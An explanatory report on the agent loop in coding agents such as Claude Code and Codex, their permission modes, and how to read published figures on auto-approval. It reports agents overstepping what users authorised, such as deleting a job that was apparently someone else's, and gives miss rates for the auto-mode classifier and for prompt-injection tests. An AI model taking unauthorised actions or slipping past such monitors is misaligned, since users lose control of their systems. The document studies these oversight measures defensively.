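# Permission settings and unsupervised run length in deployed coding and computer-use agents

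## How an agent works between one human message and the next

A coding agent uses an AI model to do software work on someone's computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results. A computer-use agent works through the screen instead, clicking and typing in a browser or desktop application. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. Either can take many actions in a row after a single written request, and its permission settings let the user choose how much needs approval first, from nearly every change to almost nothing. The companies that sell the agents have begun to publish figures on how people set these permissions and how long the agents then run.

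Those figures are easy to misread without some idea of what an agent does between one human message and the next, and when a person can step in.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent combines the model with ordinary software, called the harness in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, that supplies tools and keeps track of the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. That reply goes to the user, who then has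 control again.

A tool call, or action, is one step that the agent takes through software, such as reading a file, running a command, or clicking a button. The model only writes out the proposed action, and the harness executes it. Permission settings are possible because the harness can hold a proposed action until a person responds.

For example, a developer who maintains an online shop's code might find that an automated test, which checks the total of a discounted order, has started to fail. She asks the agent to find out why and fix it. The agent might then take the eight actions below. The last column shows the minute at which she approves each prompt under Claude Code's Manual setting, which asks before most edits and commands.

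| Action | What the agent does | What comes back | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the test suite | One failure: the total is a cent too high | Minute 1 |
| 2 | Reads the test file | The name of the function under test | None needed |
| 3 | Searches the project for that function | Its location | None needed |
| 4 | Reads the file | The code rounds the price before it applies the discount | None needed |
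| 5 | Edits the file so that rounding comes last | Confirmation | Minute 4 |
| 6 | Runs the suite again | The discount test passes, but a refund test now fails | Minute 5 |
| 7 | Edits the refund code to match | Confirmation | Minute 8 |
| 8 | Runs the suite again | Everything passes | Minute 9 |

At minute 12 the agent posts a short summary of the fix and stops. Nobody wrote down the eight actions beforehand. The agent took action 7 only because of what it found in action 6, and a different bug might have taken three actions or eighty. Bolin mentions that a Codex agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

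The model also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the work ordinarily ends when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. "Finished" in a log therefore means only that the model stopped calling tools, and the developer has to check whether the fix is right.

### Where a person can step in

The request is the first point where a person can influence a run, and the only one that every run has in some form. A precise request settles many decisions in advance. If the developer had written that refunds must keep their current rounding, action 7 would have been different.

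She could also have asked for a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and explores but does not edit the source files until it has proposed a plan to the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the possible responses: approve the plan and let the work run, approve it but review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. Here the plan would have come after action 4 and would have proposed moving the rounding step. It would probably not have mentioned refunds, because that problem appeared only after the first edit, and the user's approval would have covered only what the agent had found by then.

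A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. The example has five, two for edits and three for test runs. Codex also uses permission prompts. OpenAI describes an approval policy that controls when the agent must stop and ask, paired with a sandbox that enforces limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Refusing an action does not necessarily end the work. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, explains that the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

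The developer can intervene without waiting for a prompt. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running action, and the agent waits for her next instruction. If she instead types a correction while the agent is busy, the message is queued and the model reads it once the current tool calls finish, so a human message appears in the middle of work that never stopped. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, from a catalogue of agents at MIT, also records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time, and that with automatic approval on, it can take multiple steps without asking.

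Sometimes the agent stops to ask the user a question. After action 6, for example, the model could have asked whether refunds should follow the new rounding rule. Such a question returns control to the user, just as a finished answer does.

Finally, the developer reviews the work by reading the changed lines and perhaps running the program herself, then accepts it or asks for more. How much she can repair at this point depends on what the agent did. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so she can restore both edited files. Anthropic says this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. If one of the eight actions had changed live customer records, her review at minute 12 would have come too late to prevent it.

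### Turns, sessions and unsupervised intervals

A turn is the agent's work from a human message until the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports how people use Claude Code, counts the agent as stopped when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. By that definition, the whole discount repair is one twelve-minute turn. Bolin uses "turn" in the same sense.

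Programmers also use "turn" for something much smaller. The *Agent loop* guide defines a turn as one pass through the loop, which is one reply from the model together with any tool calls in it. By that definition, the developer's request would take nine turns, eight with an action and one for the closing summary. The count would change if the model asked for two files at once, since one reply can contain several tool calls. A limit of eight turns in a program's settings would stop this run before its final message. Published figures on how long turns last make sense only with the longer meaning.

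A session is one continuous exchange of one or more turns between a user and an agent. If the developer reads the summary and asks for another test that covers empty orders, she starts a second turn in the same session. The model still has the first turn's messages and results, in full or in summary. She can also close the program and resume the session later. The time from a session's start to its end is therefore a poor measure of how long the agent worked.

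An unsupervised interval is a stretch of agent work with no human message, approval or interruption. In the table, her approvals divide the twelve-minute turn into six intervals, the longest of which (minutes 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12) last three minutes each. If she had answered every prompt immediately, switching approval off would save no time. The same eight actions would still take twelve minutes, so a table of turn durations would show no difference between the two runs, but the whole turn would now be one unsupervised interval.

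If a turn contains *T* minutes of agent work and a person steps in *k* times, the work is divided into *k* + 1 unsupervised intervals, the longest of which lasts between *T*/(*k* + 1) and *T* minutes. With twelve minutes of work and five approvals, for example, the longest interval is at least two minutes. Someone who knows only the duration of a turn therefore knows the maximum possible length of an unsupervised interval within it, but can't tell how much shorter the actual intervals were.

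Waiting for a person also makes the length of a turn harder to interpret. If the developer steps away just as the permission prompt for action 7 appears and comes back twenty minutes later, the turn now lasts thirty-two minutes, although the agent has done no more work and acted no more independently. A permission prompt is not one of Anthropic's three ways for a turn to end, so this wait can count toward the turn's length. University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which estimates response times from recorded logs, includes the time spent waiting for tools within a request and leaves out the human wait after it. That rule removes the pause before the developer's next message, but it does not by itself distinguish a slow test suite from an unanswered prompt.

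"Unsupervised" means only that no human input was recorded during the interval, and a person may still have been paying close attention. A developer who watches all twelve minutes on her screen, ready to press Escape, produces the same interval as one who has gone to lunch. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it counts, which need not involve approving every action. The length of an interval doesn't show whether anyone was in that position.

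Researchers still track this interval because it is one observable sign of how much authority people give AI systems. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The developer who answers five prompts is something like an approver, and turning the prompts off makes her closer to an observer, even though the model is the same. The pattern of human input shows this difference, which test scores would miss. Jellyfish Research declines to define autonomy in *AI Agent Autonomy* and sorts agents by turn duration instead, but Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy, partly because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. Turn duration also doesn't show what the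 agent decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Most of the eight actions involve only execution. The change to the refund code is arguably planning, since it alters how the shop treats a case that the developer never raised, yet it may have taken only a few seconds.

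### Runs that a script starts

Everything so far assumes interactive use, in which a person types a request and can answer while the agent works. Both products also run from scripts, with instructions written in advance and often nobody at the keyboard. Many software projects rerun their tests automatically, a practice called continuous integration. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* gives an example, very close to the discount repair, in which a failed test run automatically starts Codex. Codex has instructions to reproduce the failure, make the smallest change that fixes it and run the tests again. The script then saves the result and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project, with a note that someone should review it before anyone merges it.

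A run started by a script can involve the same eight actions. A human still wrote the request, perhaps months earlier, and may review the outcome, but nobody intervenes in between, so permissions have to be set beforehand. Codex starts such runs in a read-only sandbox, and the script has to grant permission to edit. Claude Code starts them in Manual mode. With nobody to ask, it denies any action that needs approval unless a saved rule or part of the surrounding program allows it. A script can also specify that no one is available, and Anthropic says Claude Code then removes the tool the model uses to ask the user questions. Unless a developer has built an application that passes each permission request on to a person, the whole run is one unsupervised interval.

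Most published figures leave out non-interactive runs. Anthropic's figures on turn duration and approval cover only interactive Claude Code sessions. Its later study of coding sessions has the same restriction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the excluded non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably join them into sessions, so it cannot measure how long those agents run between human inputs. The published intervals therefore come mainly from exchanges that a person started and could have stopped.

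## What each permission setting lets an agent do without asking

The discount repair stopped for five permission prompts because the developer was using Claude Code's Manual mode. A permission mode determines which actions run without a prompt. In other modes, the same eight actions would have produced three prompts or none.

The settings are easier to compare using four common actions: editing a project file, running the tests, installing a package and pushing to a shared branch. A package is code that someone else publishes and the agent downloads for the project to use. Pushing to a shared branch sends the agent's changes to the copy of the project that colleagues work from, so it can affect other people straight away. An edit can stay on one machine until somebody looks at it.

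### Claude Code's modes and rules

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files and runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, but it asks before almost everything else. Accept-edits mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands, such as move, copy and delete, inside the project folder. It still asks before every test run. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests accept-edits for people who prefer to review changes afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) made Claude Code ask, even in this mode, before writing to certain files, including shell startup files and some build-tool settings, because the computer may later execute what they contain.

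Plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but the agent may need to run commands to investigate the problem first. If auto mode is available, a second AI model, called a classifier, normally decides whether each command may run, instead of the user. When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and switch to auto mode in one response, which may be the last human input before the agent finishes.

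Bypass mode lets all four actions run immediately, without a prompt or a classifier check. There are a few exceptions. For example, Claude Code still asks before it runs a command it recognises as deleting the user's home folder. Since September 2026, if nobody answers that prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command so that an unattended session can continue. A later release lets users turn this prompt off. Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

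Don't-ask mode is for scripts and never prompts the user. It refuses any action that would cause a prompt in Manual mode, unless the user has approved that kind of action in advance.

Users can add rules to these modes. An allow rule lets a named kind of command run without asking, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule forces a prompt. If the developer saves an allow rule for the exact command that runs her tests, the session stays in Manual mode but three of her five prompts disappear. A rule that allows every Python command permits much more, because a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass.

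Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which limits the files and networks that a command can reach. With one sandbox setting, commands run inside those limits without a prompt, even in a session labelled Manual. The mode alone therefore doesn't show how many prompts the user saw.

### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex keeps its sandbox separate from its approval policy, so a user can tighten one and loosen the other. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists three sandbox settings: read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access, where "workspace" means roughly the project folder. The sandbox works at the operating-system level, so a command that tries to write outside the permitted area fails even if the model was wrong about where it was writing.

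Suppose the developer lets Codex write to the project folder but gives it no network access. Codex can edit the discount code and run the tests without asking. Installing a package requires a download, which the sandbox blocks. Codex can then ask her to allow the command, unless she has turned approvals off and kept the sandbox, in which case the installation fails.

Each preset combines a sandbox setting with an approval setting. Full Access removes both the sandbox's limits and the approvals, making it the counterpart of Claude Code's bypass mode. Auto-review has an automated reviewer decide on approvals. OpenAI advises newcomers to start with tight settings and loosen them only for trusted projects or specific needs.

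The choice between these presets can make a large difference to security. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on July 2026 versions of the products. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review. The gap between the two presets is more useful here than either percentage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these results. Anthropic commissioned the test and sells the competing product, and it acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

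The table shows whether a human gets a prompt before each action. It assumes an ordinary source file and no saved rules except the one in the second row. The Codex rows with a project sandbox assume no network access.

| Setting | Edit a project file | Run tests | Install a package | Push to a shared branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code: Manual, with an allow rule for the test command | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
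| Claude Code: accept edits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code: plan, with auto mode available | Blocked until the user approves the plan | No, classifier decides | No, classifier decides | No, classifier decides |
| Claude Code: auto | No | No, classifier decides | No, classifier decides | No, classifier decides |
| Claude Code: don't ask | No, refused | No, refused | No, refused | No, refused |
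| Claude Code: bypass | No | No | No | No |
| Codex: project sandbox, user approves exceptions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Codex: project sandbox, Auto-review | No | No | No, reviewer decides | No, reviewer decides |
| Codex: Full Access | No | No | No | No |

The last column shows that the number of prompts is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Users get no prompt for the push in bypass, auto or don't-ask mode, but the push goes ahead in bypass mode, the classifier may stop it in auto mode, and Claude Code refuses it in don't-ask mode. "Auto-approve" is a general term for any setting under which actions run without a human approving each one. It covers both auto mode and bypass mode, so a figure for auto-approval may combine users who have an automated check with users who have none.

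### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies its checks in a fixed order, beginning with the user's saved rules. An allow rule for one test command lets that command run directly. Claude Code suspends much broader rules, such as one that allows any shell command, because they would keep the most powerful commands from reaching the classifier. It restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode.

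Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, then run immediately. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users can review such edits later through version control, the record of changes that most software projects keep. But edits to certain configuration files go to the classifier, and in an interactive session Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder.

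The remaining actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, a fast filter that leans towards blocking first allows or flags each action. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something harmful.

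The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and an action can serve the user's goal without being authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else, so auto mode is designed to block that kind of guess.

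The classifier also considers what the user writes during the session. If the developer types "don't push", it should block pushes until she withdraws the instruction. Claude Code can lose that message when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. An instruction that allows a blocked action has to be more specific than one that forbids it. To allow a blocked force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, she has to name the branch as well as the action.

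By default, an agent can install packages that the project already lists and make ordinary pushes to the project's own repository without asking. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but by late 2026 the default rules allowed them, while still blocking force pushes and pushes that would expose secrets. If a user never changed her settings, her agent would have become able to change the main copy of her team's code without asking.

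When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries another approach, and the user gets a notification. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for permission again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

These limits bring back a human only if one is available. In the March version, a scripted run that couldn't reach a person ended when it hit either limit. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude now keeps working.

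In the discount repair, the developer would probably have seen no prompts. The file reads, the search and both edits would have run immediately, and the classifier would have reviewed the three test runs.

### What the March 2026 error rates mean

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. These mistakes probably cluster, because Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Someone with an unusual set-up could therefore reach the three-block limit quickly. If the mistakes came at random, a session would need about 5,000 actions to accumulate twenty of them, and three in a row would be extremely rare.

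The other error is more serious. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee authorised. In each case, either the employee refused the action at the time or someone flagged it later. Auto mode let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that somebody had noticed, so it doesn't measure how auto mode would handle mistakes that nobody caught.

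In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

Catching more overreaching actions also means blocking more ordinary ones. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, about twenty times as many as the full system. The second look removed most of those unnecessary blocks but let more overreaching actions through. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter auto mode, but it would have interrupted the agent's work far more often.

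The company called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It also warned against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. This caution seems right given the 17% miss rate, though how much that rate matters in practice depends on how carefully people review their permission prompts.

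Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, so the March rates do not describe the auto mode of late 2026. It moved the classifier to a newer default model, added many rules and gave it more information about the project. It also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which built artificial attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic reports that after further changes, the share of these attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% should not be compared with the 17% from March, because these attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 actions in March came from an agent trying to help.

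### Is an agent freer without prompts or without walls?

Two developers might each give an agent the discount repair. One runs the agent in bypass mode inside a sealed container, with a copy of the project but no network access or passwords. The other runs hers in Manual mode on her own laptop, where she is logged in to the company's servers. It's unclear which agent has more freedom.

The agent in the container needs less human input. It can take all eight actions in one unsupervised interval, and could take eight hundred if the job needed them. But it can't download a package or push to a shared branch, and the worst it can do is ruin a copy. If its user approves, the agent on the laptop can download packages and push to shared branches, and may be able to change the company's servers.

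Without consent, the laptop agent can do little more than read files, while the container agent can change anything in its copy. The laptop agent's extra powers all require consent, so they arguably don't count as freedom as long as the user considers each request. If she approves prompts out of habit, a careless keystroke could let the agent change the company's servers, which the container agent can't reach however inattentive its user is.

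The container agent works longer without a person, but the laptop agent has access to more. Figures on prompts and unsupervised intervals measure how long an agent works without a person. The container agent would correctly rank as more independent on these figures, but they would be a poor guide to which agent could do more damage.

A count of sessions in bypass mode supports only limited conclusions, because it can include both an agent in a sealed container and one on a laptop full of customer data. Anthropic lists a container, virtual machine or comparable sandbox as a requirement for fully unattended runs in bypass mode, but Claude Code lets people start the mode on an ordinary computer once they accept a warning.

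Most real setups fall between the two examples. Codex can run a task on a copy of the project in an isolated cloud environment, or work on the user's own files inside a local sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write, but commands can still delete the project folder. A container with a working login to the company's servers doesn't fully isolate the agent, because the agent can use that login to affect things outside the container.

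### When auto mode became the default

Users initially had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) dates the research preview to that week. The preview started on the Team plan, a subscription for organisations, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that Enterprise customers and API users, who pay for direct access to the models, would get it within days. Anthropic still recommended isolated environments at this stage, but by September its settings guide treated isolation as optional extra protection for auto mode.

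Anthropic says the feature reached the Pro plan, which is for individuals, in the week of May 18–22. In early June, customers who use Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft could also opt in.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code might ask once whether they wanted to switch. A rise in auto mode use after mid-August would be weak evidence of what users prefer, because many users no longer had to select the mode to be in it.

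On August 14, enterprise, API and cloud-service customers still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change that within about a month, but the release notes show that it took slightly longer. On September 19, Anthropic moved these customers by default to a version of the classifier that adds no separate charge. On September 25, it made auto mode the default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers. On September 28, it extended the default to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

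Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and may also do so on older versions of Claude Code. Administrators at other organisations can choose another default or remove auto mode.

On September 29, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some non-interactive scripted runs, including those through outside cloud providers. It reversed the change on October 16, so these runs again start in Manual mode.

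Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. It would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations. An Enterprise developer might therefore have found auto mode already on in the terminal while her company's other Claude apps still required approval.

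## How often users turn approval prompts off

Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approval more often than new users do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude run without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in the user's place, didn't reach customers until late March 2026, so these users didn't have that check.

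### What the experience curve can show

Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily. That is probably part of the explanation, but the auto-approve share can also rise without any user changing their habits. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do, and those who approve by hand quit more often, perhaps because the prompts annoy them. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach their 750th session, the auto-approve share has doubled from 20% to 40%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

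The users at the far end of the curve were unusually active. The results were published only five months after September 19, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users reached that count late in the period, while newcomers' sessions could fall anywhere in it. If a better model had led everyone to relax their settings in January, that would also have made the curve rise.

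Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but changed the setting only later. Experienced users may also take on longer tasks, where approving every step becomes impractical.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115. Trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action all affected how closely people checked an agent's work. The same developer might therefore auto-approve everything in a throwaway project but check each command on a customer's system, a difference that is hidden when users are averaged by experience.

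After 750 sessions, the heaviest users apparently still kept manual approval on in more than half of their sessions, despite the rise in automatic approval.

### Bypass mode and "don't ask again"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second set of figures, on settings rather than experience, and used them to argue that auto mode should become the default. High figures for loose settings support that argument, though nothing suggests that Anthropic miscounted. The table lists them beside the February result.

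| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Population | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approve | Interactive sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025, by experience | Published February 2026 |
| 25% | Sessions that start in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Published August 2026 |
| 62% | People who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | Published August 2026 |
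| 49.5% | People who have manually created an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | June 2026 |

These figures count different things, so comparing them in order of publication does not show that auto-approval fell from 40% to 25% or rose to 62%.

The 25% figure is the closest to a measure of current behaviour. It covers only the mode a session starts in, and users can switch partway through. It also leaves out sessions in auto mode, which had been available for several months by then. The share of sessions in which nobody approved each action must therefore have been higher than 25%, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

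The 62% includes people who turned off approval only once, so the figure can be high even when the behaviour is rare. Suppose every user has a 2% chance of choosing bypass mode in each session. After fifty sessions, about 64% of users will have used it at least once, although only about 2% of sessions ran in it.

The 62% also includes people who turned off very few prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, clicking "don't ask again" on a shell command saved that permission permanently, but only for that command in that project folder. If the developer with the discount bug had clicked it for her test command, she would still have approved both edits, but she would count towards the 62% just as much as someone who has used bypass mode every day for a year.

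A share of sessions can also differ greatly from a share of users because some people use the product far more than others. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, describes a developer at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. If he changed his default mode, the session share would move about 48 times as much as if a newcomer with 50 sessions did.

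One user works in auto mode but switches to accept-edits for live infrastructure, so that he can check each tool call himself. Counting sessions can put each of his sessions under the mode he chose, but counting users who have ever tried each mode would put him under both, so these shares of users can add up to more than 100%.

### What saved rules allow

Most of the allow rules behind the 49.5% seem to be broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules for interpreters (programs that run code), such as Python or Node. That code can do almost anything, so Anthropic treats these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

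The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users have a rule that allows practically anything, and almost nobody who writes a rule writes only narrow ones. In the second case, the share is 48% of the 49.5% who have written a rule, or about 24% of active users. So either about a quarter or about half of active command-line users had effectively removed the prompt for shell commands, even if their sessions were still labelled Manual.

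Evidence from outside Anthropic fits the lower figure somewhat better. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public code projects on GitHub. It found a general Python rule in 14.5% of the files, a general Node rule in 14.4%, and a rule for the Bash shell in 2.6%. Together, these rules cover at most 31.5% of the files, which would be the total if no file contained more than one. Nearly all the files belong to people who have saved some permission, so the share should be much higher if almost everyone who writes rules has a broad one.

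But this comparison is inconclusive, because UpGuard counted settings files and Anthropic counted people. A developer with ten projects can have ten settings files, and one broad rule in any of them may be enough to put her in Anthropic's count. UpGuard also published in January, five months before Anthropic's date, and Anthropic says the share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

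That growth can't continue for long, since at one percentage point a week every active user would have a rule within a year. It also doesn't necessarily mean people were becoming more permissive. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share can keep rising while people write new rules at the same rate as before. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired of the prompts. Someone who saves a rule for that reason may give the agent a permission that lasts until the rule is deleted.

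UpGuard's files also contain risky rules that a count of interpreters would leave out. About 22% allowed the command that deletes files, and about 20% allowed pushes. The most common risky permission, in 29% of files, was for find, a search utility with an option that runs any other command. Only 1.1% of files contained any deny rule.

These percentages probably don't apply to Claude Code users in general. UpGuard's sample includes only people who published this kind of settings file, which developers normally keep out of public projects. These people may be less careful than average, or they may be working on hobby projects where little can go wrong. The sample also leaves out most people who never save a permission, since they would usually have no such file, and this pushes the percentages up.

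UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), does not account for these limits. It reports a share of files as a share of developers, and "unrestricted" overstates a rule that allows one kind of command. The data support the narrower claim that about a fifth of the published files allowed Claude Code to delete files or push changes without asking.

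### How new users change the total

The overall auto-approval rate can change with the mix of newcomers and veterans, even if its definition and each user's behaviour stay the same. Suppose 60 of 100 sessions come from newcomers and 40 from veterans. Newcomers auto-approve in 20% of their sessions and veterans in 40%, roughly as in Anthropic's February data. Auto-approval is then used in 12 newcomer sessions and 16 veteran sessions, or 28% overall.

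Now the product becomes popular and newcomer sessions double to 120. With the same habits as before, newcomers auto-approve in 24 sessions and veterans in 16, so the overall rate falls to 25% (40 of 160). Someone who saw only the overall rate could conclude that users were growing more cautious, even though neither group changed its behavior.

More generally, if a fraction *s* of the sessions comes from newcomers, the overall share is 40 − 20*s* percent, so it must be between 20% and 40%, depending only on the mix of users.

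This composition effect can also hide a real change. Suppose newcomer sessions had doubled but the overall share had stayed at 28%. About 45 of the 160 sessions would then be auto-approved, with only 24 of those coming from newcomers. The veterans' share must therefore have risen from 40% to about 52%, even though the overall share didn't move. When growth slows, the effect reverses, and the overall share rises as newcomers become veterans and few people replace them.

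The mix of users changed quickly during this period. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold from August 2025. The multiple is so large partly because there were few such users at first, but the growth means that Codex averages from 2025 and 2026 would describe quite different groups of people.

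The effect also makes it hard to compare the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode with the earlier curve. If newcomers had accounted for three quarters of sessions, the February rates would have given 25% overall without any change in users' habits. Some users who wanted fewer prompts had probably also moved to auto mode by then. Anthropic could separate these explanations by publishing the bypass share at each level of experience, or by recalculating the total with a fixed mix of users.

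### Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

The most direct evidence on Codex comes from inside OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review mode accounted for most of the company's Codex desktop usage in late April, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

A setting can cover a majority of tokens without being used by a majority of people. Auto-review makes long runs easier, and long runs use more tokens. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the most active 10% of users of Cursor, another coding agent, accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If only those users adopted a setting, it would cover almost two thirds of tokens but only 10% of users. OpenAI's employees are also not typical customers.

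Trębacz and colleagues also found that a "sizable minority" of internal OpenAI users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file gave Codex permanent permission to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. The post doesn't give the share of users, inside or outside OpenAI, who run Codex in Full Access.

Even if OpenAI published that share, it would not be directly comparable with Claude Code's bypass figure, because Codex users see fewer prompts and so have less reason to turn them off. In its default mode, Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without asking. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and would not have needed approval.

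Cursor publishes figures on token use, the size of code changes and the use of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), but not on how many users let commands run automatically. Such a count might include people who did not mean to allow this. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user complains that the prompt for a single command included an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked. This is only one user's account, but if it is accurate, anyone who approved the command without noticing the box would have changed the setting for all their agents.

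It's unclear whether GitHub has published a comparable figure for Copilot. This is a serious gap because Copilot was the most widely used coding agent in Stack Overflow's late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Another 6% chose "mostly", defined as letting agents work for long periods on both simple and complex tasks without stepping in, according to chart text reproduced in traeai's repost of the article. In response to a separate question, 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval.

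These answers and Anthropic's finding that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" can both be true. A developer who clicked "don't ask again" for her test command but reviews everything else could honestly say that she never runs an agent on autopilot. The survey also relies on self-reports, while Anthropic can see which settings its users used. In addition, the survey covers users of many products, some of which ask for approval much less often than Claude Code's Manual mode.

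Surveys of how much code agents write don't measure how often users turn approval prompts off. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of their recent work code was fully generated by agents. The same answer could come from a developer who approved every edit by hand or from one who used bypass mode.

### After auto mode became the default

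Until the default changed in August 2026, most people in auto mode were there because they or an administrator had chosen it. The share of users in auto mode was therefore a rough measure of how many people wanted fewer prompts, but it no longer is.

Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 have deliberately selected auto mode, 30 have selected Manual mode, and 40 have never touched the setting. When the default changes from Manual to auto, those 40 users switch with it, and the share in auto mode rises from 30% to 70% although nobody has come to trust the agent more. Before the change in August, the same 40 users made Manual mode look more popular than it was, so the earlier numbers probably understated how many users would accept fewer prompts if they didn't have to look for the setting.

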